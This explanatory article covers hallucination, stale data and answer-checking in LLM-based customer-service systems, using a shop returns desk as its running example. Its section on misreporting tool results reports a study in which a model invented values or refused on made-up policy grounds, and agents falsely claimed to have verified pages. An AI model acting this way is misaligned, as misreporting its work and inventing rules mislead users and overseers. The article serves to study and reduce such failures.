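The effect of search varied by model and subject. It made a very large difference to Opus on research and medicine but no clear difference on programming, where the small rise could be chance. It did not help GPT-5.2 on the legal questions. The high rates without search are partly due to the task, which required models to produce exact citations from memory. Fan and colleagues also made the questions hard on purpose, basing half of the research ones on papers with few citations, so their results are no reason to expect 30% of everyday answers to fail. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, including GPT-5 (71.8% without search) and Gemini 3 Pro (61.9%).

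What search fixed, mostly, was sources that don't exist. On the research questions, the share of claims with a missing or wrongly described source fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The other failure is a real source that does not say what the model claims, and it is harder to catch because the link works and the title looks right. Subtracting the bad references from the total hallucination rate gives the share of claims that failed for this reason alone:

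| Research questions | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 − 38.6 = 45.4% | 29.6 − 7.0 = 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 75.3 − 28.1 = 47.2% | 52.6 − 6.4 = 46.2% |

Search led GPT-5.2 to cite real papers instead of invented ones, but it barely reduced claims that the cited paper didn't support. For Opus, search halved such claims. Fan and colleagues think the choice of sources probably explains the difference, since Claude cited more encyclopedia-style pages and GPT cited more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links their search returned.

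The judge also relies on retrieval, so it can miss the relevant passage and mark a supported claim as unsupported. On about 120 research claims, it agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the source was real. On whether the source supported the claim, it agreed with them only 87.9% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The figures for unsupported claims are therefore less certain, but an error of that size could not account for GPT-5.2's 46%.

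In the three subjects with citations, hallucinations became more common as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later, because the context included the model's earlier mistakes.

Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions, some about invented papers and artworks and some about obscure real ones. The models were more likely to guess about the obscure items and to abstain on the invented ones. Having a little knowledge seems to make a model more likely to guess, much as having an incomplete set of passages does in the Google study.

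A company's own search can reproduce the PDF problem. If it returns only two lines of a contract, the model can cite a real source without having received the clause on another page that limits those lines. The model needs a way to open the full section before it answers.

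## Reading live data and keeping it current

The model needs a tool call to find out whether a colleague has already refunded the order, because policy documents don't show this. In a tool call, a program looks up the record in the order system and puts a copy in the context. The copy is accurate at the moment of the lookup but doesn't update afterwards.

### How a tool call works

1. The software lists the available tools in the context, with each tool's name, purpose and arguments.
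2. The model writes a call as text. For the customer's order, this might be `get_order("4471")`. If the tool is a general database connection, the call contains a full query in SQL, the standard language for databases.
3. A program runs the call against the live system.
4. The program adds the result to the context as text, such as "price $240, delivered 20 May, refunded: no".
5. The model writes its answer, or makes another call if it needs more.

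The model can retrieve the wrong data, misreport the right data, or use data that has changed since it was retrieved. The data also enters the context as text, so, as with a document, the model can still answer from what it learned in training instead.

### Queries that run but return the wrong data

A database rejects a query that misspells a column name, but it runs a valid query that retrieves the wrong data. Suppose the order left the warehouse on 8 May and arrived on 20 May. If the query uses the dispatch date instead of the delivery date, the return appears to come after 31 days instead of 19, and the company refuses it under a 30-day policy.

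Such mistakes are hard to spot because the query usually still runs. In an early trial reported in *ESQ-Bench* (2026), the small model GPT-4o-mini wrote 46 queries. The database ran 45 of them, but only 28 returned the right result. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that misreadings of the question or the database caused 36.1% of errors on one well-known benchmark. Leading models detected errors of this kind with only about 75% accuracy, so asking a second model to check the query is a weak safeguard.

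Written definitions help more. A semantic layer, which the model reads before it writes the query, describes what each table, column and business term means. With carefully prepared layers, the system in *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) answered 515 of 547 questions correctly (94%), but only 10 of 18 in the smallest group. A returns desk can avoid most of the problem by giving the model a fixed tool like `get_order` instead of letting it write SQL. A programmer chooses the delivery column once, and the model supplies only the order number.

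### Misreporting what the tool returned

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool and then gave it a result it couldn't use. With a typical business prompt, 14.1% of its answers to 688 questions were dishonest. In those answers, the model either stated a value that the result didn't support or declined to answer for an invented reason, such as a policy against sharing account balances.

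The rate of dishonest answers depended mostly on how the tool reported the problem. When the tool returned an explicit error, none of the answers were dishonest. When it returned "status: ok" with the value blacked out, 45.3% were, and when it returned "ok" with outdated or expired data, 18.6% were. Adding one sentence that required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering cut the overall rate to 0.87%. Like any instruction that encourages abstention, this sentence also needs testing on lookups that work. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) also found that agents made fewer unsupported claims, such as "I verified the page" after the browser has timed out, when they had to follow a set format for reporting their evidence.

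The results suggest fixing the tool first. If the order system can't supply a delivery date, or the only one it has is from last week's backup, the tool should return an error instead of an "ok" with a blank or an old date.

### When the source changes after the model has read it

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes an agent that maintains the software for an online shop. The agent reads a settings file that sets the minimum order for free shipping at 100. Someone then lowers the minimum to 50 without the agent's knowledge. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent says no because its context still contains the old minimum.

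The experiment tested three models on 40 questions whose answers were in files. For each question, the agent read a file in which a fact had been altered. The original was then restored, so the correct answer was in the file but the agent's context still contained the altered one.

Their remedy, Concord, is software that sits between the agent and its sources. It links each tool result in the context to the file and lines it came from. When those lines change, Concord finds every result that depends on them. If the edit is small, it replaces the old text in the context with the new text. Otherwise, it removes the old text and makes the agent read the file again. The table shows how many of the 40 questions each model answered correctly.

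| Remedy | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| A notice that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| The agent must view the changes before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The notice helped mainly when it prompted the agent to read the file again. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it did so, and in 6 of the 22 where it didn't. Making the agent view the changes worked better but took many extra steps. Concord used 46% fewer tokens than that method, and also fewer than doing nothing.

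The prototype got a perfect score on 40 questions, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. It detects only edits made through one editing tool, whereas staff, customers and couriers can all change a shop's records. It also doesn't correct anything the agent has already written from the old text, so a note such as "this order doesn't ship free" remains after the repair.

Reading again helps only if the tool goes back to the source, and web tools often don't. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, asked four companies' web tools for numbers that change every few seconds or minutes, such as the latest block in a cryptocurrency's ledger. Google's answers were almost always current. OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven, because those tools reused stored copies of pages. They did so even when a page's settings disallowed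 it. An agent that checks a courier's public tracking page this way could report a parcel as undelivered half a day after it arrived. A direct connection to the courier's system avoids these stored copies. Anthropic's tool does report when it fetched each page, so software can reject a copy that is too old.

### When the old and new values are both in the context

Reading live data again usually adds the new value below the old one, and models don't always pick the new one. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave the small model Qwen2.5-7B texts that kept assigning new values to the same item and asked for the current value. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were earlier values of that item. The model had almost no trouble with texts of the same length without such updates.

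Stronger models can handle more updates, but they still make many errors on long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had to work out the current state from logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between warehouse slots. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude answered 18 correctly, and nine of its other replies hit the output limit. When the researchers supplied a snapshot of the final state instead of the log, both models answered all 40 correctly. Part of that difference comes from having to replay thousands of dependent moves, so old values in the log aren't the only cause.

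Guo and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the current value from the internal activations of two open models. When a model had answered with an old value, the probe gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, versus 3–6% with shuffled labels. The models' activations therefore still held the current value in some form, but a probe can't show that the models used it.

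The likely problem is selection. In the failed cases, the model's attention heads drew more heavily on the old values. The researchers illustrate this with a simplified model that copies one value, with a probability equal to that value's share of attention. If the current value has the scaled attention score $s_c$ and the $k$ old ones have scores $s_1$ to $s_k$, then

$$\frac{P(\text{current value})}{P(\text{any old value})} = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j}}.$$

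With eight old values and equal scores, the current value is chosen only one time in nine. Each further update lowers those odds by adding another old value, even if the current value's score stays the same. Real models are far more complicated, but when the researchers redirected attention towards the current value, accuracy on direct questions rose by 45 to 79 percentage points in five small models. That supports the explanation, at least for models of that size.

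### What a prompt can and can't fix

Telling a model to "use the latest value" gives it no new information and leaves every old value in place. The warehouse logs came with explicit rules, and the models still got most of the answers wrong. Stating the current value just before the question works better, but the gain varies by model. It raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 5% to 98% but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 42% to 65%. To write such a reminder, the software must already know the current value, so it could delete the old ones instead.

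The placement of an instruction also affects how well it works. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose tools changed without warning, for instance when a calendar renamed its "attendees" field "guests". Agents that had already used the old version completed only 46% of later tasks. A notice about the update raised this to 50%. An instruction to check the documentation lowered it to 29% when placed in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, because the agents followed it on the first task and then stopped. Placing the same instruction at the end of the new request raised success to 99%. The instruction made almost no difference when the documentation left out the answer.

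Users can also reintroduce an outdated value. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations in which a later remark implicitly makes an earlier one obsolete. For example, someone who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the change in 92% of such cases when asked about it directly, but corrected the user in only 30% when the user assumed the old fact in a question. A customer who writes "I know I've missed the 14-day deadline" could mislead the returns desk in the same way.

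Chao and colleagues had more success with a system that decides which older facts still hold as soon as a new one arrives, before anyone asks a question. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

### Archived policies in a search index

Many companies keep superseded policies for their records, often in the same index as the current ones, where similarity search can barely tell them apart.

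Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *ContextNest* with 30 questions about company documents. For each of six documents, they wrote an outdated version that contradicted the current one on five facts, then asked about those facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 93% of the questions correctly when a keyword search covered all the documents, 90% when it covered only the current ones, and 97% when the software selected published documents by their tags.

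Restricting the search didn't raise the score, but each of these gaps amounts to a single question, and the individual errors are more informative. When asked which error format the company's interfaces use, the model confidently gave the retired answer because the unrestricted search had returned the archived standard. The case for restricting the search to current documents is that it rules out this serious kind of error. But it doesn't help when the search misses a relevant passage. Both searches missed the guide that defines a "SEV1" incident because it shared few words with the question, while selecting by tag found it because it was already marked as a guide to incidents. The lead author's company makes ContextNest, and the researchers present the test as a demonstration, not a benchmark.

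Filtering by date works on single facts too. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, first tried to detect changed facts by similarity, but this barely beat chance. "Port 8000" and "port 8080" are more similar than two rewordings of the same fact often are. The paper's system, MemStrata, breaks each fact into a subject, a relation and a value. When a new fact has the same subject and relation but a different value, the system records an end date for the old fact and leaves it out of later searches.

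When a small model had to answer, it gave the old value 15–40% of the time with ordinary retrieval and 0–3% of the time with MemStrata. The test sentences were identical apart from the changed value, which makes matching much easier than it would be in real correspondence. Yadav also develops MemStrata.

Marking a policy as revoked only helps if the system acts on the mark. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five systems that store facts for agents, and none enforced revocation in every case. Two returned both the revoked policy and its replacement, and ranked the revoked one higher in every scenario. The agent received only the text of each policy, without its status or date.

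The software has to compare an order's delivery date with the dates each version covers, because the newest version isn't always the right one. An order that the shop delivered on 29 April, for example, still falls under the 14-day rule.

### Correcting the refusal

Suppose the shop's agent keeps notes between conversations and copied the 14-day policy into them on 28 April. On 8 June it looks up the customer's order, finds that it arrived 19 days ago, and tells her that the return window closed on 3 June. The order record and the arithmetic are right. The following procedure would have prevented the refusal.

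1. Record the source, version and time of every read. The note would then carry the label "returns policy, version 1, read 28 April", and a program could see that the shop has since published version 2.

2. Replace old values instead of adding new ones below them. The program removes the 14-day text from the notes and inserts the current policy. It also deletes anything the agent concluded from the old text, including "window closed on 3 June". The shop can keep the full history in a log that the model doesn't read.

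3. Restrict search to published versions, and choose among them by the date that decides the case. Here that is the delivery date, 20 May, which selects version 2.

4. Read again just before answering or acting. The agent now has the 30-day rule, the 10% fee and a fresh order record, so it can offer $216. If it is going to issue the refund itself, it should read the order once more immediately beforehand, in case a colleague has already paid it.

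A program, rather than the model, should decide when to read live data again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) asked people whether an agent should repeat a lookup after various delays and compared their choices with the models'. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%, where guessing scores 50%.

The program can use a simple estimate. If a source changes at random $\lambda$ times a day on average, the chance that a copy $a$ days old is out of date is

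$$P(\text{stale}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda a}.$$

An hour-old copy of an order record that changes twice a day has about an 8% chance of being out of date. For a policy that changes once a year, the chance is about 0.01% for an hour-old copy and 11% for the agent's 41-day-old note. The shop could reasonably read the order before every reply and the policy once per conversation, then read both again before moving any money. A read straight after a change can still return the old record, because some systems take time to show saved changes.

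The customer has already received one wrong answer, and her next message may repeat it: "Since I'm too late to return it, could I have store credit?" The agent's fresh copy of the policy contradicts her premise, but the results from *STALE* suggest that the model may well accept it anyway. The safest approach is for the software to calculate the deadline, 19 June, and put it beside her message, so the model can tell her she still has 11 days.

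## Checking an answer against its sources

Even with the current policy, a fresh order record and a calculated deadline in its context, the model may write something that none of them supports. A checker, which is a program or model that decides whether given evidence supports a claim, can catch some of these errors before the customer reads them. Suppose the shop's model drafts this reply on 8 June:

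> Your order arrived on 20 May, so you can return it until 19 June. That leaves you 14 days. You will get back $216, which is the price less our 10% restocking fee. We will email you a prepaid return label.

Most of this reply is right, so a single verdict on all of it isn't much use. It would either block a correct refund or let through a promise the shop never made.

### Claim by claim

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that splits an answer into parts. The procedure below adapts this checker to the shop and adds a repair step.

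1. Split the answer into single claims. A model rewrites each sentence as claims that make sense on their own, keeping every number, date and negation. "That leaves you 14 days" becomes "From 8 June, the customer has 14 days left to return the order." The model reads only the answer at this stage, so the policy can't influence how it words the claims.

2. Find the best evidence for each claim. The checker first compares the claim with short, overlapping groups of sentences from the context, because a judge can miss a small contradiction in a long text. It then reads the whole context, using the first results only as hints. The $216 refund needs this second reading, since the price is in the order record and the fee is in the policy.

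3. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is absent. The checker copies out the sentences behind each verdict so that a person can review them.

4. Revise the answer or withhold it. One failed claim is enough to stop the reply from going out as it stands.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The order arrived on 20 May | Order record | Supported |
| The customer can return it until 19 June | Order record and the 30-day rule | Supported |
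| She has 14 days left | From 8 June to 19 June is 11 days | Contradicted |
| The restocking fee is 10% | Policy, section on charges | Supported |
| The refund is $216 | $240 price and the 10% fee | Supported |
| The shop will email a prepaid label | None | Absent |

The software can change 14 days to 11 because the evidence contains the right number. It has no answer about the label, so the software has to remove that sentence and can say "Our policy does not cover return postage" instead. The revised reply needs another check because rewriting can introduce new errors. If it fails again, or if the failed claim is the refund amount, a member of staff should take over.

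Yu and colleagues tested their checker on 408 answers from RAGTruth, a widely used collection of model answers in which people have marked the unsupported parts. Of the answers it flagged, 84.5% contained an unsupported claim (its precision), and it flagged 71.8% of the answers that contained one (its recall). F1, the usual way to combine the two, runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are high. The checker's F1 was 0.776, against 0.424 for the best competing method. Most of the gain came from checking single claims against short groups of sentences, while the second reading helped only on some of the data.

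The labels in such tests are unreliable. RAGTruth's original annotators marked 86 unsupported passages in those 408 answers, and a later team marked 865. A checker that caught an error the original annotators missed would have been scored as wrong, so accuracy figures based on the original labels need some caution.

The verdicts are also worth keeping if another agent will use the answer. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed unsupported claims through a chain of five small models, each writing a summary for the next. When the same model did all five steps, an average of 31% of the final text was new, unsupported detail. When each claim was passed along with its source and a label giving its support status, the figure was 2%. Some of that difference may come from the format, since a model can easily copy a claim unchanged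 from a labelled field.

### How accurate the checkers are

The cheapest checkers are classifiers, small models trained on labelled examples to return a score. A well-known one is HHEM, from Vectara, which sells retrieval and hallucination-detection software. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to judge whether the source supports the answer. It needs no special training but costs more to run.

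*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds on four collections of summaries with human labels. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good summaries a checker passes and the share of bad ones it flags. Guessing scores 50%. One collection, FaithBench, is hard by design because it uses articles whose summaries earlier checkers, including HHEM and GPT-4o, had disagreed on.

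| Checker | Average of four collections | FaithBench alone |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (classifier) | 65.8% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (classifier) | 73.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 76.6% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini-high (judge) | 75.0% | 68.8% |
| o3-mini-high with marked examples | not tested | 84.0% |

A different prompt raised GPT-4o's average to 77.4%, the best in the comparison. Splitting the summaries into claims gave GPT-4o a lower average, 73.0%, although that test also used another prompt. Splitting always shows which claim to fix, but its effect on accuracy depends on the checker.

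The last row of the table is FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues developed. FaithBench contains ten summaries of each article, so when the judge graded one summary, its prompt could include the other nine, with the errors that people had marked in them. The method works only where people have already marked answers about the same document. It suits a returns desk, which answers the same few questions about the same policy every day. Staff could mark a handful of past replies about refunds and add them to the judge's prompt, then replace them when the policy changes.

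An accuracy of 84% still produces many false alarms when errors are rare. The judge flagged 81% of the summaries with clear errors (322 of 396) and 13% of the good ones (27 of 203). If the shop sends 1,000 replies and 50 contain an error, a checker with the same rates catches about 41 of them and also stops about 126 correct replies. If each stopped reply takes $4 of staff time to review, the shop pays about $16 for every error it catches. That is worth paying to prevent a wrong refund but not a clumsy sentence.

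The same judge passed 50 of 84 summaries whose worst fault was a detail that was true but not in the article. In company work, an equivalent addition would be a statement about how shops usually operate. A judge for the returns desk therefore needs examples that mark such additions as errors.

### Comparing probabilities with and without the document

A checker can also reuse the two scores behind context-aware decoding, the method that exaggerates the difference a document makes to each token. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, has a model score each sentence of a finished answer twice, once with the context $c$ and once with no context:

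$$\text{gap}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t \in y}\log\frac{p(y_t \mid c,\, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $y$ is the sentence, $|y|$ its length in tokens and $y_{<t}$ the answer up to token $t$. A small gap means the model would have given the sentence about the same probability without the documents, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. The scoring model doesn't have to be the one that wrote the answer.

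On RAGTruth, the method ranked a random unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a random supported one 72–75% of the time, depending on the scoring model, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a small trained classifier raised this to 77%. With a very small scoring model, the method used about 1/47 as much computation as an LLM judge. The judge and a trained fact-checker that read the full context were both more accurate than the method.

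The gap measures whether a sentence depends on the context, so a misreading of the context can also score high. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, the policy changed the probability of $240 from 0.90 to 0.55 (a gap of −0.5), of $216 from 0.02 to 0.40 (3.0), and of $24 from 0.001 to 0.05 (3.9). The method would correctly flag $240, but it would rate the mistaken $24 as better grounded than the correct $216. It can also wrongly flag a supported fact if the scoring model already gives that fact a high probability without the context, and Bouke found it weakest on short factual questions for that reason. It seems best suited to choosing which sentences a slower checker should read.

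### Evidence that isn't prose

Some checkers highlight the unsupported words instead of grading a whole claim or answer. In the shop's draft, such a checker should mark "14 days" and the sentence about the label. Locating the unsupported words is harder than detecting that an answer contains an error. LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, for example, had an F1 of 0.82 on RAGTruth for identifying answers with errors but only 0.57 for marking the erroneous characters.

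Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, trained that detector and built a benchmark to test highlighting on material other than ordinary prose. They started from correct answers and had a model propose small changes, such as a wrong version number or an invented function name. A program then made each change, which gave the exact location of the wrong characters. The 74,285 new examples cover computer code, the output of developers' tools, and structured documents with headings and tables. The table gives F1 scores for how well two models' highlighting matched the changed characters.

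| Evidence | LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B (trained on this task) | gpt-oss-120b (judge, untrained) |
|---|---|---|
| Software project descriptions | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Wikipedia pages | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Research papers | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Code | 0.60 | 0.18 |

An earlier LettuceDetect model, trained on prose, scored 0.17 on code, and the best untrained judge reached only 0.22 even with a prompt written for the task. MiniCheck-7B, a classifier that judges whole answers, had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50 in a test where half the answers contained an error, so it must have flagged nearly every answer.

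In most of their errors on code, the judges marked correct new lines as unsupported because those lines weren't in the existing files. But a programmer who asks for a fix wants new lines, so the judge has to decide whether they follow from the request and the surrounding code. A judge could make the same mistake with a correct refund of $216, since the figure appears in neither the policy nor the order record.

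The trained detector had an advantage because it learned from errors generated by the same process as those in the test, although the test used different projects and documents. Real errors may look different and may be much rarer than in the benchmark, where half of the new examples contain one. But under the same conditions, the judges did reasonably well on documents and badly on tool output, so a company shouldn't assume that a checker tested on articles will also work on its order records. When the evidence is a single field, ordinary code is the better checker. For example, a program can compare the date in a reply with the delivery date in the record without interpreting language.

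### What a citation shows

A citation can point to a real source that doesn't support the claim, as often happened in HalluHard. The checking procedure above can catch this error by comparing each claim with the document it cites.

A citation can also be correct without reflecting how the model produced the answer. Suppose a model replies, "You have 30 days to return your order [returns policy]." The shop does allow 30 days, but many shops do the same, and the model might have written the number from memory and then added the reference. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) call a citation faithful only if the model used the cited document to construct the answer.

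The text of the answer can't show whether the model used the policy it cites. The simplest test is to edit a copy of the policy to allow 45 days and ask again. If the model still answers 30 days and cites the policy, it isn't using the rule it cites. This test has the same weakness as the experiments that set memory against context, because an implausible edit may make the model rely on its memory more than it normally would.

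Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for the cause. Van Dort and Heuss asked Llama-3.1-8B simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured how this changed how likely the model was to open a citation bracket after the answer rather than end the sentence.

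Much of the decision to cite depended on matching names. The model carried a signal from "Uganda" in the document to "Uganda" in the question, and altering that signal could break or restore the citation even though the question was the same in both runs. The activations at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive, as they should have been if the model had cited the document because it took the answer from it. Apparently, the model can decide whether to cite through a process partly separate from the one that produces the answer.

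Many components contributed to citing. Disrupting one attention head removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but no single component could reliably produce a citation. When the researchers amplified the components that favoured citing, the model added over 90% of the citations it had missed. On harder questions that required several documents, the same approach raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right ones from 0.1% to 2.4%. This shows that the components affect citing in general, but amplifying them is far from a usable fix.

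The evidence comes from one small model answering short factual questions, and most of the examples have the same sentence structure. Larger models may cite differently. Still, name matching would explain a familiar kind of bad citation, where the source is about the right subject but doesn't support the claim.

A correct citation is enough for a customer asking today, because the policy does support the 30 days. Faithfulness matters to the shop when the policy changes. If the model has been writing "30 days" from memory, its citations will look fine until the change, and afterwards it will keep writing "30 days".

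### What an exact quotation guarantees

If the model has to quote its source, a program can search the document for the quoted words. This check needs no judge and, if the program is correct, it proves that the words are in the document. The quotation should be at least a full clause, since "10%" might match an unrelated figure, such as a discount. The program should search only the cited document, because otherwise a quotation from an old policy could pass as one from the new policy.

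A quotation that matches its source may still not support the conclusion. The model could write "You will receive $240" and correctly quote "Customers may return an order within 30 days of delivery." The quoted sentence doesn't include an amount, and the fee clause that shows $240 is wrong is in another section. A quotation can also leave out an exception in the next line or accurately repeat a mistake in the source.

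Quotation therefore reduces the checker's work but doesn't eliminate it. Once a program has confirmed that the quoted words appear in the source, a judge or a person only has to decide whether they support the claim and whether the surrounding text changes their meaning. Showing the paragraph around the quotation makes the second question easier to answer.

### Why the leaderboards disagree

Published hallucination rates come from the same kinds of checker, so the checkers' errors affect them too. The rates also measure different things. The table shows how some models scored on three well-known leaderboards in 2025. FACTS Grounding gives the share of responses that passed, so higher is better, and the other two give the share that failed, so lower is better. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the table.

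| Model | FACTS Grounding, December 2025 | Vectara, late 2025 | FaithJudge, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | – | 6.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | – | 6.26% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | over 10% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 13.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.8% | over 10% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | – | 11.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | – | 3.3% | – |

The first column comes from Cheng and colleagues, the second from Vectara's announcement of its current leaderboard and the third from the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro came fourth of 15 models on FACTS Grounding but was not in the top 25 on Vectara's leaderboard, where the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite came first.

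Differences in the tasks explain some of this. FACTS Grounding has 1,719 requests to answer questions about a document, summarise it or rewrite it. Vectara's test uses more than 7,700 articles and asks only for summaries, with the instruction "Do not infer." FaithJudge covers summaries, questions and descriptions written from structured data. A company that wants answers to questions may learn little from a ranking based on summaries. The refund question needs arithmetic. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) explains that the benchmark deliberately excludes it, and Vectara's prompt appears to rule it out.

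Length matters because a response usually fails if any claim in it is unsupported. If a model gets each claim right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the share of ten-claim answers with no error is

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82.$$

If each claim has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, nearly one in five ten-claim answers will contain an error. With 20 claims, it is one in three. For 99% of ten-claim answers to be free of error, each claim would have to be right 99.9% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, since one outdated policy can spoil several claims, so the share of ten-claim answers without errors may be somewhat higher than the 82% this calculation gives. A model that writes longer answers will still usually score worse, even if its individual claims are just as accurate. Vectara's articles run to 32,000 tokens and its prompt allows a summary up to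 a fifth as long as the article, so part of the higher error rate on long articles may come from longer summaries containing more claims. Vectara's original leaderboard used articles with a median length of about 217 words.

Refusals can also change how models rank. Suppose a model receives 1,000 documents, refuses to summarise 200, and makes an unsupported claim in 40 of its 800 summaries. Vectara leaves refusals out, so the model's hallucination rate is 40 in 800, or 5%. FACTS Grounding counts refusals and evasive answers as failures, so the model's score is 760 in 1,000, or 76%. Vectara does publish the share of documents each model summarised, and its chart of the top 25 left out models that summarised fewer than 95%.

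The choice of judge may have the largest effect. FACTS Grounding originally used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges, partly because judges tend to favour answers from their own family of models. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3%, apparently with those judges. Cheng and colleagues kept the requests, replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and changed the judges' prompt slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored 69.9%. The two results may come from different versions of the model, but the new judges are the more likely reason for most of the 15-point drop.

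Cheng and colleagues also compared the new judges with human raters on 320 responses. Their published figures imply that 252 were grounded. GPT-5 passed 73% of these and Gemini passed 83%. Of the 68 ungrounded responses, GPT-5 caught 46 and Gemini caught 33. If the judges made errors at the same rate on the leaderboard, a model whose every response was grounded would score only about 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of its responses were ungrounded. The 78% figure is rough, since some models' responses may be harder to grade than others, but it shows why these scores are more useful for comparing models than as error rates.

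Vectara scores summaries with its commercial version of HHEM and counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. The open version did only moderately well in the comparison by Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, though the commercial version may be better. Vectara sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, so it benefits when the hallucination rates on its leaderboard look high.

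### How many test questions are enough

A company can use the leaderboards to choose a few candidates, but it needs its own test to find out how often a system fails on its documents. A perfect result in a small test proves less than it seems to. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent questions is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

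$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.01.$$

A system that makes no errors in 300 questions may still be wrong 1% of the time. If the shop answers 20,000 questions a year, that is 200 wrong answers. When a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of questions gives the approximate upper limit on the plausible error rate, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions without an error. Three errors in 300 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.6%.

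These limits hold only if the test questions are a random sample of what customers ask. Three hundred versions of the refund question mostly test one clause of one policy. A test built from questions that staff remember will probably miss unusual ones, such as a question about an order delivered the day before the policy changed.

The grading also has to be accurate. If an LLM judge misses 19% of errors, as FaithJudge did on FaithBench, and finds none in a test, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2% instead of 1%. With a judge that misses half of all errors, as Gemini did on the ungrounded responses in the FACTS comparison, the limit would double to 2%. People should therefore grade at least a random sample of the test themselves, including answers the judge passed, because checking only the flagged answers would not reveal the errors it missed.

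## Checking an action before it reaches the live system

If the shop's model mistakenly writes that a customer will get $240 back, staff can stop the reply or send a correction. An agent that can issue refunds may pay her the $240, and recovering the extra $24 is much harder. The payment also changes the order's record, so later lookups will show the incorrect refund.

### Clean and silent failures

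*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) distinguishes two ways an action can go wrong. In a clean failure, the system refuses the action or the action has no effect, and the agent finds out. In a silent failure, the action has the wrong effect and nothing reports an error. If the shop's agent mistypes an order number and no such order exists, the refund tool returns an error and the agent can look up the right number. If the mistyped number belongs to someone else's order, the tool refunds that customer instead and returns "ok".

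Agents seem to cope fairly well with errors that a tool reports. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on business software, tool errors were about as common in successful tasks as in failed ones. But an agent can't react to a failure that no tool reports. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini as a service agent for a simulated airline whose tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong and no tool had returned an error.

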